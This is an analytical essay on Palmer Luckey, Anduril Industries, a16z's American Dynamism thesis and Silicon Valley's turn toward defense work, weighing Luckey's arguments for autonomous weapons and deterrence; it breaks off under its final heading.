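# Palmer Luckey, American Dynamism and Silicon Valley's turn toward defense work

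## Who Palmer Luckey is, and why technology companies had turned away from the Pentagon

Palmer Luckey (born 1992) is an American inventor and businessman who designed the Oculus Rift, the headset that revived virtual reality as an industry. In 2017 he co-founded Anduril Industries, which makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers and the software that connects them. Anduril is the most prominent weapons maker in defense tech, the industry's name for venture-funded companies that sell software, drones and weapons to armed forces. These companies compete with the legacy contractors, the large established arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) promotes this kind of investment under the name American Dynamism.

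In the mid-2010s most venture investors avoided defense work, and many programmers thought it disgraceful. Both attitudes have changed, and Luckey has become the public face of that change. It is debatable how much of it he caused and whether he makes weapons look like fun, as his critics complain.

### The Pentagon and the programmers

The American computer industry was built partly with military money. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the ARPANET, which developed into the internet, and the Air Force's Minuteman missile program was one of the first big customers for integrated circuits. Then the consumer and business markets outgrew the military one. By the 2010s the largest companies in Silicon Valley made their money from advertising, phones and cloud computing. They did not need the Pentagon's business, and selling to it took years of paperwork.

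Investors mostly stayed away too. When Anduril started, defense "was not a category that attracted significant venture investment", its chief executive Brian Schimpf recalled in a statement reprinted by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026). Founders have a reason to say they were early, but Schimpf's co-founder Trae Stephens had a similar experience as an investor. Stephens had left Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies and armies, for the venture firm Founders Fund, where he looked for startups that worked closely with the government. He found almost none apart from Palantir itself and the rocket company SpaceX.

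Some engineers also felt something closer to shame about military work. In 2018, Google employees wrote a letter against a Pentagon contract, warning that the company would "join the ranks of companies like Palantir, Raytheon, and General Dynamics" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). They evidently expected their colleagues to wince at those names without further explanation. But a year later, when announcing its investment in Anduril, a16z (2019) insisted that plenty of talented people in Silicon Valley wanted to work on military problems. The firm had a financial interest in that being true, but Anduril did find people to hire.

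### Project Maven and the Google revolt

The contract was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun in 2017. Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch, and Maven applied computer vision to the backlog. Engineers train a program on labeled images until it can pick out people and objects in new footage. According to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don't want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018), the program would flag images for human review from thousands of hours of footage. Google's share of the work was modest. 9to5Google reported that the company supplied open-source object-recognition software, already available to its cloud customers, for use on unclassified data.

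Maven was therefore not an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Google relied on this distinction. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, defended the deal at a company-wide meeting, and Google described the work as "non-offensive". That description of the software was accurate, as far as anyone has shown, but it did not answer the workers' objection, which was about what the military would do with the results. A program that finds people in drone video can also help somebody aim at them, and the New York Times report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* noted that Maven could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

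The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in March 2018, and newspapers were reporting on the letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai by early April. It began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). To the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing such work anyway, they replied, in a passage Common Dreams also quoted, that Google had more to lose because its motto was "Don't Be Evil" and billions of people used its products.

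The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. Reports gave about 3,100 in early April and usually about 4,000 by the middle of May. In June the socialist magazine Jacobin wrote of nearly 5,000 in an introduction that circulated on the Nexa (2018) mailing list. These numbers are consistent with a petition that kept growing, and "about 4,000" is the safest figure because several outlets reported it. Reports of resignations also vary. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) repeated Gizmodo's count of about a dozen, while Jacobin reported "dozens".

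Google's parent company employed roughly 85,000 people that spring, so about one in twenty had signed. Academics added an open letter of support, and in early June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. On June 7 the company published principles for its AI work. The sociologist Casilli (2018) observed in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that Google pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would go on working with the military. The workers had won their first demand in full and perhaps half of the second, since a ban on AI weapons is much narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Google has since reversed its ban on AI weapons.

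For a few years, though, executives and Pentagon officials had reason to think that a determined minority of engineers could make one of the world's richest companies drop a military customer. Fortune (2026) recalled a time when threats to resign and a petition with thousands of names could sway Google's leadership. Maven continued without Google, and American soldiers were using a system of that name in 2026.

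### From Oculus to Anduril

Luckey had left the mainstream tech industry a year before the Google revolt, over a different dispute. He grew up in Long Beach, California, began building virtual reality headsets at 16 and finished his first prototype in his parents' garage at 17. As a student, he worked part-time at a University of Southern California laboratory that was designing cheap virtual reality systems for an Army research project that treated veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder.

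Luckey founded Oculus VR in April 2012 and raised $2.4 million for the Rift on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, nearly ten times his target. Facebook bought the company for about $2 billion in 2014, when he was 21.

In September 2016 the press reported that Luckey had given $10,000 to Nimble America, a group supporting Donald Trump that had put up a billboard of Hillary Clinton with the words "Too Big to Jail". Some game developers suspended their support for Oculus. Luckey apologized publicly for the harm to the company's image. He left Facebook in March 2017, and neither he nor Facebook gave a reason at the time.

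The two sides have since given incompatible reasons for Luckey's departure. Luckey says that Facebook fired him over his political donation, a claim he repeated on 60 Minutes in May 2025, when he put the sum at $9,000. Facebook denies it. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018 why the company had fired Luckey, Zuckerberg declined to discuss the details but said that "it was not because of a political view". That November the Wall Street Journal, which had seen internal emails, reported that Facebook executives including Zuckerberg had pressed Luckey to declare public support for the libertarian candidate Gary Johnson instead of Trump. It also reported that Luckey's lawyer had negotiated a payout of at least $100 million by arguing that Facebook had broken a California law against punishing employees for political activity.

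The emails and the money make Luckey's version easier to believe than a flat denial, but they do not prove it. Companies pay to avoid lawsuits they might have won. Luckey also had other troubles. In February 2017 a Texas jury awarded the games company ZeniMax $500 million in a case against Oculus and its leaders, including $50 million from Luckey personally, though the judge later threw out his share. Part of the disagreement may also be about wording. If Facebook got rid of Luckey because of the uproar over his donation, he could fairly call that a firing over politics, and the company could tell itself that his opinions had nothing to do with it.

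Luckey has more or less won the public argument over why he was fired. In *Inside Anduril*, a long profile of the company for Fortune, Garfinkle (2026) mentions his "Trump-support-induced firing" in passing, as settled fact. This version lasted because it appealed to people who thought that Silicon Valley looked down on Trump voters and soldiers alike. They saw a gifted young inventor whom the Valley had thrown out, and who then made a second fortune doing the work that Google's engineers had refused. The story gained a fitting end in 2025, when Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, became Anduril's partner on a military headset.

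Luckey and his partners incorporated Anduril in April 2017, a year before the Google letter, so the company cannot have been a response to it. Luckey complained to Garfinkle that "the Trump guy who got fired" and went "from video games to war" is a much easier story for the media than the fact that Schimpf, a Democrat who raised money for Joe Biden, runs Anduril.

### What Anduril makes and how it sells

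Schimpf has been chief executive from the start. He, Stephens and another co-founder, Matt Grimm, had worked at Palantir, and the fifth founder, Joe Chen, came from Oculus. Their first product was the Sentry tower, a solar-powered mast with cameras, radar and software that detects people and vehicles automatically. The team built it in a few months in the California desert and showed it to the Department of Homeland Security in September 2017. The towers became Anduril's first sale, and US Customs and Border Protection now uses them along the border.

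The software behind the towers grew into Lattice, which is now part of everything Anduril sells. It combines data from thousands of sensors on one live map and uses AI models to recommend what to do, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). The sensors can come from other manufacturers, so an army that runs its radars and drones through Lattice has a reason to keep paying for it whoever built the hardware.

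Around this core Anduril has added drones that ram other drones, the Barracuda cruise missile, the Ghost Shark robot submarine for the Australian navy and an uncrewed combat aircraft for the US Air Force. Some of these products come close to being autonomous weapons. With the armed version of the small Bolt drone, for example, an operator chooses the target and the angle of attack, and the drone can then fly the strike on its own. Used this way, the Bolt falls outside the definition because a human has selected the target. But that selection is a step in the procedure, which can be changed in software much faster than a factory can change an aircraft.

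Anduril also departs from custom in who pays for development. Traditionally, the military writes a specification and a legacy contractor develops the weapon largely at public expense, often under a contract that covers its costs plus a fee. Anduril designs products with its investors' money and then offers them for sale. According to Garfinkle, the company claims it can deliver in two years what would take the older firms five. This approach also shifts financial risk from the government to the company. In an article about Anduril's largest contract, Fortune (2026) noted that Boeing absorbed more than $7 billion in losses after it agreed to a fixed-price arrangement for the KC-46 tanker aircraft and ran into technical problems.

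Anduril has had failures of its own. Its Altius drones reportedly crashed, missed targets and struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them, though Anduril says the forces still use them. Schimpf conceded to Garfinkle that the Altius, designed for launch from aircraft, did not suit Ukraine's needs.

Even so, the company has grown very fast. Revenue doubled to about $2.2 billion in 2025, and Anduril projects $4.3 billion for 2026, though it does not yet make a profit. Garfinkle put the staff at more than 8,000 in May 2026, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anduril Industries have?* gives an outside estimate of 10,820 for June. Anduril's valuation has risen faster than its revenue or staff. It went from $30.5 billion in June 2025 to $61 billion in May 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026).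 In October 2026 Anduril let current and former employees sell shares at a price that implies a valuation of about $90 billion, which the company confirmed to CNBC, according to Dina's *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (2026). That is about forty times its 2025 revenue. Lockheed Martin has annual sales of more than $70 billion and a market value of around $100 billion or more, so buyers of Anduril shares are paying almost entirely for sales it has not made yet.

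Anduril's largest contract is a March 2026 agreement with the Army, which news reports usually value at $20 billion. It runs for up to ten years and combines more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements into one. The U.S. Army (2026) described $20 billion as the maximum potential value and "not an obligated amount", so it may order far less. The $22 billion that Fortune (2025) reported for the headset program Anduril took over from Microsoft in 2025 is also a maximum.

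On October 6, 2026, Anduril announced a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion for submarine parts. The company will invest $3.7 billion in a shipyard near Baltimore to make them, and the Navy will pay based on the yard's output (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*). President Trump said the government would own about 40 percent of the yard. Luckey had joined Project Meridian, a new Defense Department initiative that he co-leads, a few days earlier, and reporters asked whether the two were connected. The Pentagon replied, "There's really nothing to see here" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*). Schimpf said "We win based on the merits" when asked about the company's contracts.

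## American Dynamism and the investors behind it

Some of the investors who funded Anduril's weapons also argued publicly that the work was honorable. The best-known version of the argument is Katherine Boyle's *Building American Dynamism*, which a16z published on January 14, 2022. Boyle, a former Washington Post reporter, had joined a16z the year before from the venture firm General Catalyst, where she had backed Anduril.

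### Boyle's essay

Boyle begins with *The Decadent Society*, a 2020 book in which the columnist Ross Douthat described an America of failing institutions, stagnant technology, falling birth rates and derivative culture. She agrees that institutions are failing. The withdrawal from Afghanistan had damaged the military, until then the most trusted part of government, and public schools and the medical establishment had lost trust during the pandemic.

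But she thinks Douthat was wrong about technology. The six most valuable American companies were all technology companies, whereas none of the top six had been in 1996. During the pandemic, Moderna produced a vaccine and Amazon and Zoom kept working while government floundered. Boyle concludes that the only way to renew the country is for technologists to build "companies that support the national interest".

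The argument is weak where it moves from successful companies to national renewal. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and is little evidence of whether its engineers could improve a school system or win a war. Moderna is also an awkward example, because government scientists helped design its vaccine, and the government paid for much of the testing and ordered 100 million doses before regulators had authorized it.

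Boyle gives three reasons for founders to start such companies now. The first is capital. She believes venture capitalists are better than federal agencies at taking risks and monitoring results, and a worldwide glut of money had left them looking for new places to invest. The second is talent. Since the 1970s, young people who might once have become civil servants had been going to startups instead. The third is that the customer was changing. Officials who had modern software at home were tired of using twenty-year-old programs at work, and the Defense Department had realized in the early 2010s that it needed links to Silicon Valley.

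Defense takes up little of the essay. The problems Boyle wants founders to solve range "from national security and public safety to housing and education", and Anduril appears only once, in a parenthesis with the drone makers Shield AI and Skydio. The word "weapon" does not appear. In a companion post, *Investing in American Dynamism* (2022), Boyle and her fellow partner David Ulevitch listed nine sectors for the new practice, including aerospace, defense and education.

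This grouping made arms work easier to defend. The Google employees who protested in 2018 had treated military contracts as a separate kind of work that would discredit any company that took it on. Boyle put defense in the same category as schools and housing, and she defined the category by whom the work serves, not by what the product does. An engineer who joined Anduril could now see the job as a modern form of public service. And if government cannot cope and only technologists can help, an engineer who refuses the work is letting the country down. Boyle was still pursuing the theme in 2025, when she talked on a podcast about how public service had become uncool and civic duty had collapsed (Boyle and LaBossiere, *Katherine Boyle*, 2025).

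The category also groups together products with very different effects. When they work as promised, housing startups give people somewhere to live and missiles kill people. Whether a missile does good depends on who fires it and at whom, even if it is labeled "the national interest" along with housing.

### One trillion dollars against six

Boyle argues that investors use money better than officials do. Over two decades, she writes, about $1 trillion went to venture-backed companies in the United States, while $6 trillion went to the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan. She concludes that "the outcomes are different due to incentives, not investment."

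The two sums measure different things. The first is money that investors put into companies they chose because they expected a profit. The second is the cost of fighting wars, which was not an investment made for profit. Boyle does not say in the text what her $6 trillion includes, but it is close to the estimates that Brown University's Costs of War project published in 2018 and 2019, which include interest on war debt and future medical care for veterans.

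Venture capital and war also have no common measure of success. A venture fund succeeds when a few companies earn enough to cover the losses on all the others, and the failed companies close, but a government cannot run wars that way. Investors can also turn down any problem that looks unprofitable, whereas an army has to take the task it is given, and even people with excellent incentives might have failed to build a stable Afghan state. Since almost everything else differed as well, the figures cannot show that incentives made the difference.

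A fairer test would give both kinds of organization the same job. NASA came close in 2014, when it hired Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX first flew astronauts there in 2020. Boeing did not fly a crew until 2024, and its capsule had so much trouble that NASA brought it back empty. This supports a more modest version of Boyle's claim, that a venture-backed company can sometimes beat an established contractor at a well-defined engineering task, though the government still chose the task and paid for it.

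### From slogan to fund

The phrase "American Dynamism" was slightly older than the essay. a16z first used it in 2021, when it announced Katherine Boyle's hiring, but by its own account left it largely undefined. *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, an interview in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, traces the investment practice to "It's Time to Build", an April 2020 essay by the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen.

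Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks after the essay appeared. In an interview that a16z (2026) released in February, Boyle discussed how saying "America" out loud had stunned Silicon Valley in 2022, and how the invasion "changed everything". Crediting the war is a large concession from Boyle, because she has the best claim to have changed minds by argument.

In *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (March 2025), Ulevitch and Boyle described how American Dynamism had spread "first as a meme, then as a movement", and had become a dedicated $600 million fund. A second fund followed in January 2026, which a16z's other co-founder, Ben Horowitz, put at $1.176 billion in *Why Are We Here?* (2026). It was part of more than $15 billion the firm had just raised, so American Dynamism got less than 8 percent of the total. Fortune (2026) remarked that this was less than one might have guessed, given how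 fashionable defense had become. The share may understate the firm's interest, though, since its $6.75 billion growth fund can also invest in defense companies once they are large.

The glut of capital that Boyle had counted on had ended by then. American venture firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, down from a peak of nearly $223 billion in 2022, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). Venture investment in defense tech still rose, from about $27 billion in 2024 to about $49 billion in 2025, according to the research firm PitchBook. PitchBook defines the category broadly, and narrower counts are far lower.

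In 2019, more than two years before Boyle's essay, a16z announced that it had invested in Anduril, and it led the company's next funding round in 2020. It had also invested in Shield AI and Skydio. Boyle's essay recommends all three defense companies as examples of work in the national interest. The text does not mention that her employer, a16z, held shares in them, though a legal notice underneath links to a list of the firm's investments.

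a16z has long used this kind of publicity. Fortune noted that the firm made its name partly through deliberate brand-building, which was new to venture capital in the 2010s and has since been copied by its competitors. The firm publishes essays, newsletters and podcasts. In November 2025 one of the podcasts presented Luckey, whose company a16z partly owns, as the "hero saving American defense". A listener might have mistaken this promotion by an investor for journalism.

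### Do investors profit from the mood they promote?

Critics' basic complaint is that a16z profits from the patriotism it promotes. A venture firm makes money when later investors pay more for the shares it holds than it did. Anduril was reportedly valued at a little over $1 billion when a16z first invested, a small fraction of its present valuation. Public enthusiasm helps raise such valuations because it attracts engineers and new investors and makes it easier for politicians to spend money on drones.

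Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, took the criticism further in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025), which examines how venture capital affects military norms. "Blitzscaling" is a Silicon Valley word for growing as fast as possible, even wastefully, to capture a market before anyone else can. Armies buy slowly, but venture funds depend on a few companies growing this fast, because most of the others disappoint and the fund has to return money to its own backers within about ten years.

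Schwarz argues that defense investors therefore have to change their customer, the armed forces. They promise weapons that will transform war, warn that time is running out and press for looser procurement rules. If they succeed, the armed forces adopt the investors' values along with the products, and come to see speed and scale as virtues in war and caution and testing as obstacles.

The commercial pressure that Schwarz describes is real, but its effect on the military is hard to isolate because Pentagon officials wanted to buy faster before most venture capitalists took any interest in defense. Boyle herself dates the officials' change of mind to the early 2010s, and the Defense Department opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015.

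Still, some of what Schwarz feared has happened. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major systems and its assessment of risks to civilians while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth overhauls how it buys weapons. The cuts fit Schwarz's argument, but an administration hostile to regulation in general might have made them without encouragement from investors.

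Investors have a reasonable reply, and Boyle's essay contains most of it. She defends the profit motive, arguing that professional investors care about results because, unlike bureaucrats, they are paid for them. Defense investors can add that they backed Anduril when the work was unpopular, and that they bear the loss if a weapon fails before the Pentagon has bought it.

This reply depends on how well the Pentagon judges weapons. If the Pentagon tests weapons carefully and refuses the bad ones, investors can get rich only by funding good ones, and their enthusiasm does little harm. If it buys weapons based on their reputation, the surest way for investors to make money is to improve that reputation. The cuts to testing therefore weaken the investors' case, and so does having people from the industry help the Pentagon decide what it needs.

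### Executives in uniform

After the 2024 election, people close to Donald Trump approached Trae Stephens, Anduril's chairman and an investor at Founders Fund. Fortune (2024) described this as a sign of the continuing influence of Peter Thiel, the co-founder of Palantir and Founders Fund, who had helped place several associates in the first Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, for example, worked at Thiel's investment firm before becoming US chief technology officer. He then went to Thiel-backed Scale AI and later joined Trump's transition team.

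In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, without the usual basic training. Their unit was Detachment 201, also known as the Executive Innovation Corps. The number is the code a web server returns when it has created something new. Their job was to advise the Army on technology for the equivalent of a few weeks a year. The four were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

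Critics pointed out that these men's employers wanted the military's business. Meta had announced its headset partnership with Anduril about two weeks before the ceremony, and OpenAI received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million within days of it. The Army replied that the four would not work on projects that could benefit their companies financially or pass information back to them. That rule can keep Bosworth out of a decision about headsets, but it does much less to prevent conflicts of interest in general advice, because an officer who persuades the Army to rely more on commercial AI helps every company that sells it, including his own.

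### Project Meridian

Project Meridian, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026, gives this kind of general advice an official form. Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich co-direct the study. Hegseth said they would "identify the domains that we must conquer, and capabilities we must master" rather than write new strategies or policies (Stanciuc, *Project Meridian*, 2026). In his commissioning memo, he names AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy and biotechnology as the fields that will change war, and asks for ways to start developing, testing and fielding the weapons troops will need. The findings are due by January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex.

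Anduril and Musk's company SpaceX both have large Pentagon contracts, as Demarest noted in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (2026). Hegseth presented the involvement of people like Luckey and Musk as the main purpose of the project, calling American innovators an advantage that the country's adversaries lack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who is helping to run it, had said the previous December that he wanted to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs".

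On November 2 the watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which applies when the government takes advice from a committee that includes outsiders. According to the groups' *Complaint* (2026), such a committee must have a charter, open its meetings and records to the public and have a fairly balanced membership. The groups say that Meridian had met at least twice in private and that none of its members represents concerns about the risks and costs of relying on AI in war.

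In CREW's *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth's illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026), the groups add that more than a dozen other members have substantial financial interests in the outcome. In the same piece, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen predicts that the panel, whose report is due in January, will recommend "much more spending, on more AI-enabled weaponry".

Two weeks later the groups asked the court to halt the project, preserve its records and stop the Pentagon from relying on its recommendations (POGO, *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, 2026).

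The Pentagon's defense seems to be that Meridian is not a government committee. Scott Amey of POGO complained that officials were trying to pass it off as "some kind of contractor-like service" (Federal News Network, *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026). The argument is stronger than it sounds. Michael is commissioning the study through a partner organization that the memo does not name. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a panel of experts fell outside the act because a contractor had set it up. But Hegseth commissioned Meridian in his own memo, and the Pentagon announced its leaders the same day.

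Weapons makers may legally advise the Pentagon, and a study of future weapons would be badly informed if it excluded everyone who builds them. The secrecy and the missing members are stronger grounds for objection, and the Pentagon has handled both better before. From 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of mostly technologists and business leaders. Schmidt's business interests also drew complaints, but the board worked under the advisory committee act, held public meetings and published its recommendations.

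## Luckey on stage: his arguments, his persona and the charge that he glamorizes weapons

Luckey had publicly argued for new weapons for years before the Pentagon asked him to help plan for future wars. Most of his argument appears in a conversation at Pepperdine University in California on October 1, 2024, and a talk at the TED conference on April 8, 2025. He wore a Hawaiian shirt to both, and his critics object to his showmanship about as much as to his argument.

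### The "warrior class" and the "propagandist"

Luckey got a friendly hearing at Pepperdine University. Its president, Jim Gash, interviewed him in front of 400 people and gave him a new award for "excellence in freedom", the university announced the same day.

Luckey made the remark about warriors while explaining his company's name, which is that of a king's sword in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. He said that some people think it is terrible to celebrate the power of weapons, but that every society has needed a "warrior class" of people who are "enthused and excited about enacting violence on others" in pursuit of good aims. He granted that philosophers could reasonably call such people sick in the head, but said society needed them, as well as people like him who lose no sleep over making "tools of violence". He admitted that his own life was not on the line.

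Luckey has complained that the press quotes this without its context. Nathan Robinson's hostile article in Current Affairs, *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, has one of the fullest versions in print. Robinson restored the missing sentences and thought they made the quote no better.

The full remark helps Luckey a little, because in it he defends people who are willing to fight for their country and makes good aims a condition. But a person can be willing to fight without being excited by violence, and armies work hard to teach soldiers restraint. Tolkien, who fought on the Somme, had one of his most admirable soldiers express the opposite view. Faramir says "I do not love the bright sword for its sharpness" and explains that he loves only what it defends.

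Luckey made his other famous remark in a separate part of the conversation. He had studied journalism, and he told Gash that someone had recently asked whether he still thought like a journalist. "Absolutely not, I'm a propagandist," he said, according to Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’*. He added that he would twist the truth if that got people to believe what he needed them to. An Asia Times essay opens with these words but omits the question that prompted them.

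Read together with the question, his answer sounds like a joke about a career he gave up, but he did not take it back. Anyone who wants to know how well Anduril's weapons work should therefore ask someone else, as Luckey himself has advised. He told an interviewer for the Hoover Institution (2026), "Don't trust me," explaining that he makes billions selling arms, and recommended asking the military units that are learning to use the weapons.

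### One invasion, told twice

In his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) asked the audience to imagine a surprise Chinese attack on Taiwan. In his scenario, missiles knock out air bases and command centers. American warships, "too slow and too few", sink in the Pacific, and the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days. Taiwan falls within weeks, and China takes control of the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips.

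In Luckey's second telling, the missiles fly as before, but autonomous drones that allies have already stationed nearby take off within seconds and intercept them. Robot submarines and ships strike from unexpected directions, AI-piloted fighters win the dogfights, and no Chinese soldier reaches the shore.

Luckey presented the second story as an example of deterrence, but China still attacks in it, and the weapons win the war rather than prevent it. China also has no swarms of its own in the story, although it makes most of the world's small drones and Luckey told the Hoover interviewer that China gets about ten times as much for its money as American industry does. If both sides had swarms, he could not have promised the audience a winner.

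Parts of Luckey's talk presented Anduril's company policy. His call to "launch a new golden age of defense production" appears almost word for word in testimony that Anduril gave to the House committee on competition with China.

### Would the drones keep the peace?

Luckey bases his case for deterrence on a theory of why wars happen. He says states fight only when at least one of them is wrong about who would win, because if both knew, the weaker side would give in. In his view, Putin invaded Ukraine because he expected to win. Luckey concludes that the United States should make its strength unmistakable. It does not want to send millions of people into battle, and it cannot rely on traditional ships because China has, by his figure, 232 times as much shipbuilding capacity. He therefore favors huge numbers of cheaper weapons that need few people to run them, which he says only AI makes possible.

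The theory is respectable. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued something close to it in *The Causes of War* (1973). At Pepperdine, Luckey made one exception, for jihadists, who do not make this kind of calculation.

But states can also fight when they agree about who is stronger, if they expect that to change. A government that would win this year and lose in ten years has a reason to attack now. Luckey's program could put China in that position, since he thinks a more automated navy would take about five years to become useful and ten for "the really interesting things". He would presumably respond by hurrying. One of his teams reportedly uses the slogan "China 27", which means dropping anything that will not be ready for a war in 2027.

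Software also makes military strength harder to judge. A rival can count ships from a satellite, but it cannot tell how good a targeting program is, and an army that shows off its program helps enemies counter it. Luckey says Anduril has two showrooms, one of them for government visitors only. The products in that showroom cannot deter anyone who does not know about them. If military power comes to depend on hidden software, both sides may more easily believe they would win, which is how wars begin according to Luckey's own theory.

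Robinson objects that heavily armed countries can blunder into wars that ruin everyone, and gives the First World War and the Cuban missile crisis as examples. The First World War partly supports Luckey, because both alliances thought they could win. The missile crisis is harder for Luckey to explain, because both governments knew that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still came close to one. Gizmodo and Robinson both quote Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel, who warned that faith in military power tempts governments to use it, so that peace through strength "easily enough becomes 'peace through war.'"

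When CBS asked Luckey about people who call autonomous weapons evil, he wondered whether they would like NATO to have squirt guns, or a thousand monkeys typing letters that beg Putin not to invade. The joke works against pacifists, but most people who worry about an arms race want NATO to keep its weapons and negotiate limits on some of them, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear missiles.

### The landmine and the school bus

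Luckey's best-known moral argument is about landmines. He argues that an ordinary mine will explode under a school bus as readily as under a Russian tank, while a mine with AI could tell them apart. In his view, someone who could build the better mine but refuses to let a machine decide who dies is accepting the children's deaths for the sake of a principle. *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes his conclusion: "There's no moral high ground in using inferior technology."

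This argument is effective against anyone who thinks a machine must never make such a choice, whatever the consequences. But few of Luckey's opponents want to keep ordinary landmines. Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign to ban antipersonnel mines, also helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Luckey also assumes that the smart mine works and that armies would use it only where they now use dumb ones. Armies might instead lay far more mines, and closer to roads that civilians use, so the safer mine could kill more people in total. The Brennan Center has documented Pentagon cuts to weapons testing and civilian-harm assessment, which make it harder to find out whether the mines work and how many civilians they harm.

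At TED, interviewer Bilawal Sidhu raised calls to ban autonomous weapons, and Luckey began his reply with "I love killer robots." He said that people have built devices that kill without a further decision since the first pit trap, and that the Navy's Aegis system can already fire on targets by itself. He argued that remote control cannot replace autonomy because a large war would involve too many machines to give each one an operator, and because an enemy could disable them all by jamming the radio link.

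The point about jamming is strong, but the naval precedent is weaker. A ship shooting at incoming missiles over open water has seconds to react and usually few bystanders nearby, unlike a drone hunting for vehicles in a town. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Each side can use the case. The crew misread data that the computer had recorded correctly, and having a captain give the order to fire did not save the airliner.

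Luckey's remaining argument is that somebody will build these weapons, and that if the United States does not lead, authoritarian governments without its ethical scruples will lead and set the rules. American abstention would not stop China, but leading in the technology does not guarantee that other countries will follow American rules. The United States pioneered armed drones, and dozens of countries then acquired them without adopting its restrictions.

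The record of banning biological weapons is mixed. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 and an international ban followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its program. Luckey told Axios, in an interview that Robinson quotes, that he would build nuclear weapons and battlefield tear gas but not biological weapons. He therefore rules out one whole category, though at TED he had argued against writing off an entire category of technology. He could reply that AI makes weapons more accurate, whereas biological weapons can't be aimed.

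At Pepperdine he also claimed that America's adversaries were running a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries out of using AI in weapons. Russia's and China's public votes do not fit this claim well. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, Russia voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favor.

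Even if every argument so far succeeded, "good aims" would still depend on the government that gives the orders. Robinson thinks American power has too often served bad aims. He points to the missile strike on an Iranian school, which killed more than 160 civilians according to Semafor, though he does not claim that Anduril's products were involved. Luckey cannot guarantee good aims himself, because he holds that companies must not overrule elected leaders.

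### What Luckey fears from AI

Gash asked, on a student's behalf, whether Luckey feared the power of AI. Luckey said he was worried about "dumb AI being used by evil people," not about more advanced AI.

He has kept to that ranking. In the Hoover interview he put a conscious machine with its own interests "way down the list", below diseases tailored to kill particular ethnic groups and AI-designed bacteria that destroy food supplies. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026 he talked about AI-powered attacks on computer systems too old to keep up, according to Technopolis News' *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper* (2026). He expects whoever uses AI well for defense to have the advantage in the long run, a part of his remarks that Eastmoney's *Anduril 创始人拉奇谈 AI 网络安全* (2026) carried in China.

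The ranking leaves out decent people whose AI behaves unexpectedly. The Hoover interviewer raised this by reading a warning from Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. Luckey answered that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. He said that the software that flies a fighter is different, and that engineers can make it respond the same way every time and prove that it will. He said he would bet his life that it could tell a destroyer from a fishing boat.

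He may well be right about the destroyer, but Kissinger was worried about two systems reacting to each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs that each set a price by multiplying the other's. Both programs followed their rules, and the price of a textbook about flies rose above $23 million before anyone noticed. However thoroughly an air force tests its own software, it cannot test it against the enemy's.

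### The uses of a Hawaiian shirt

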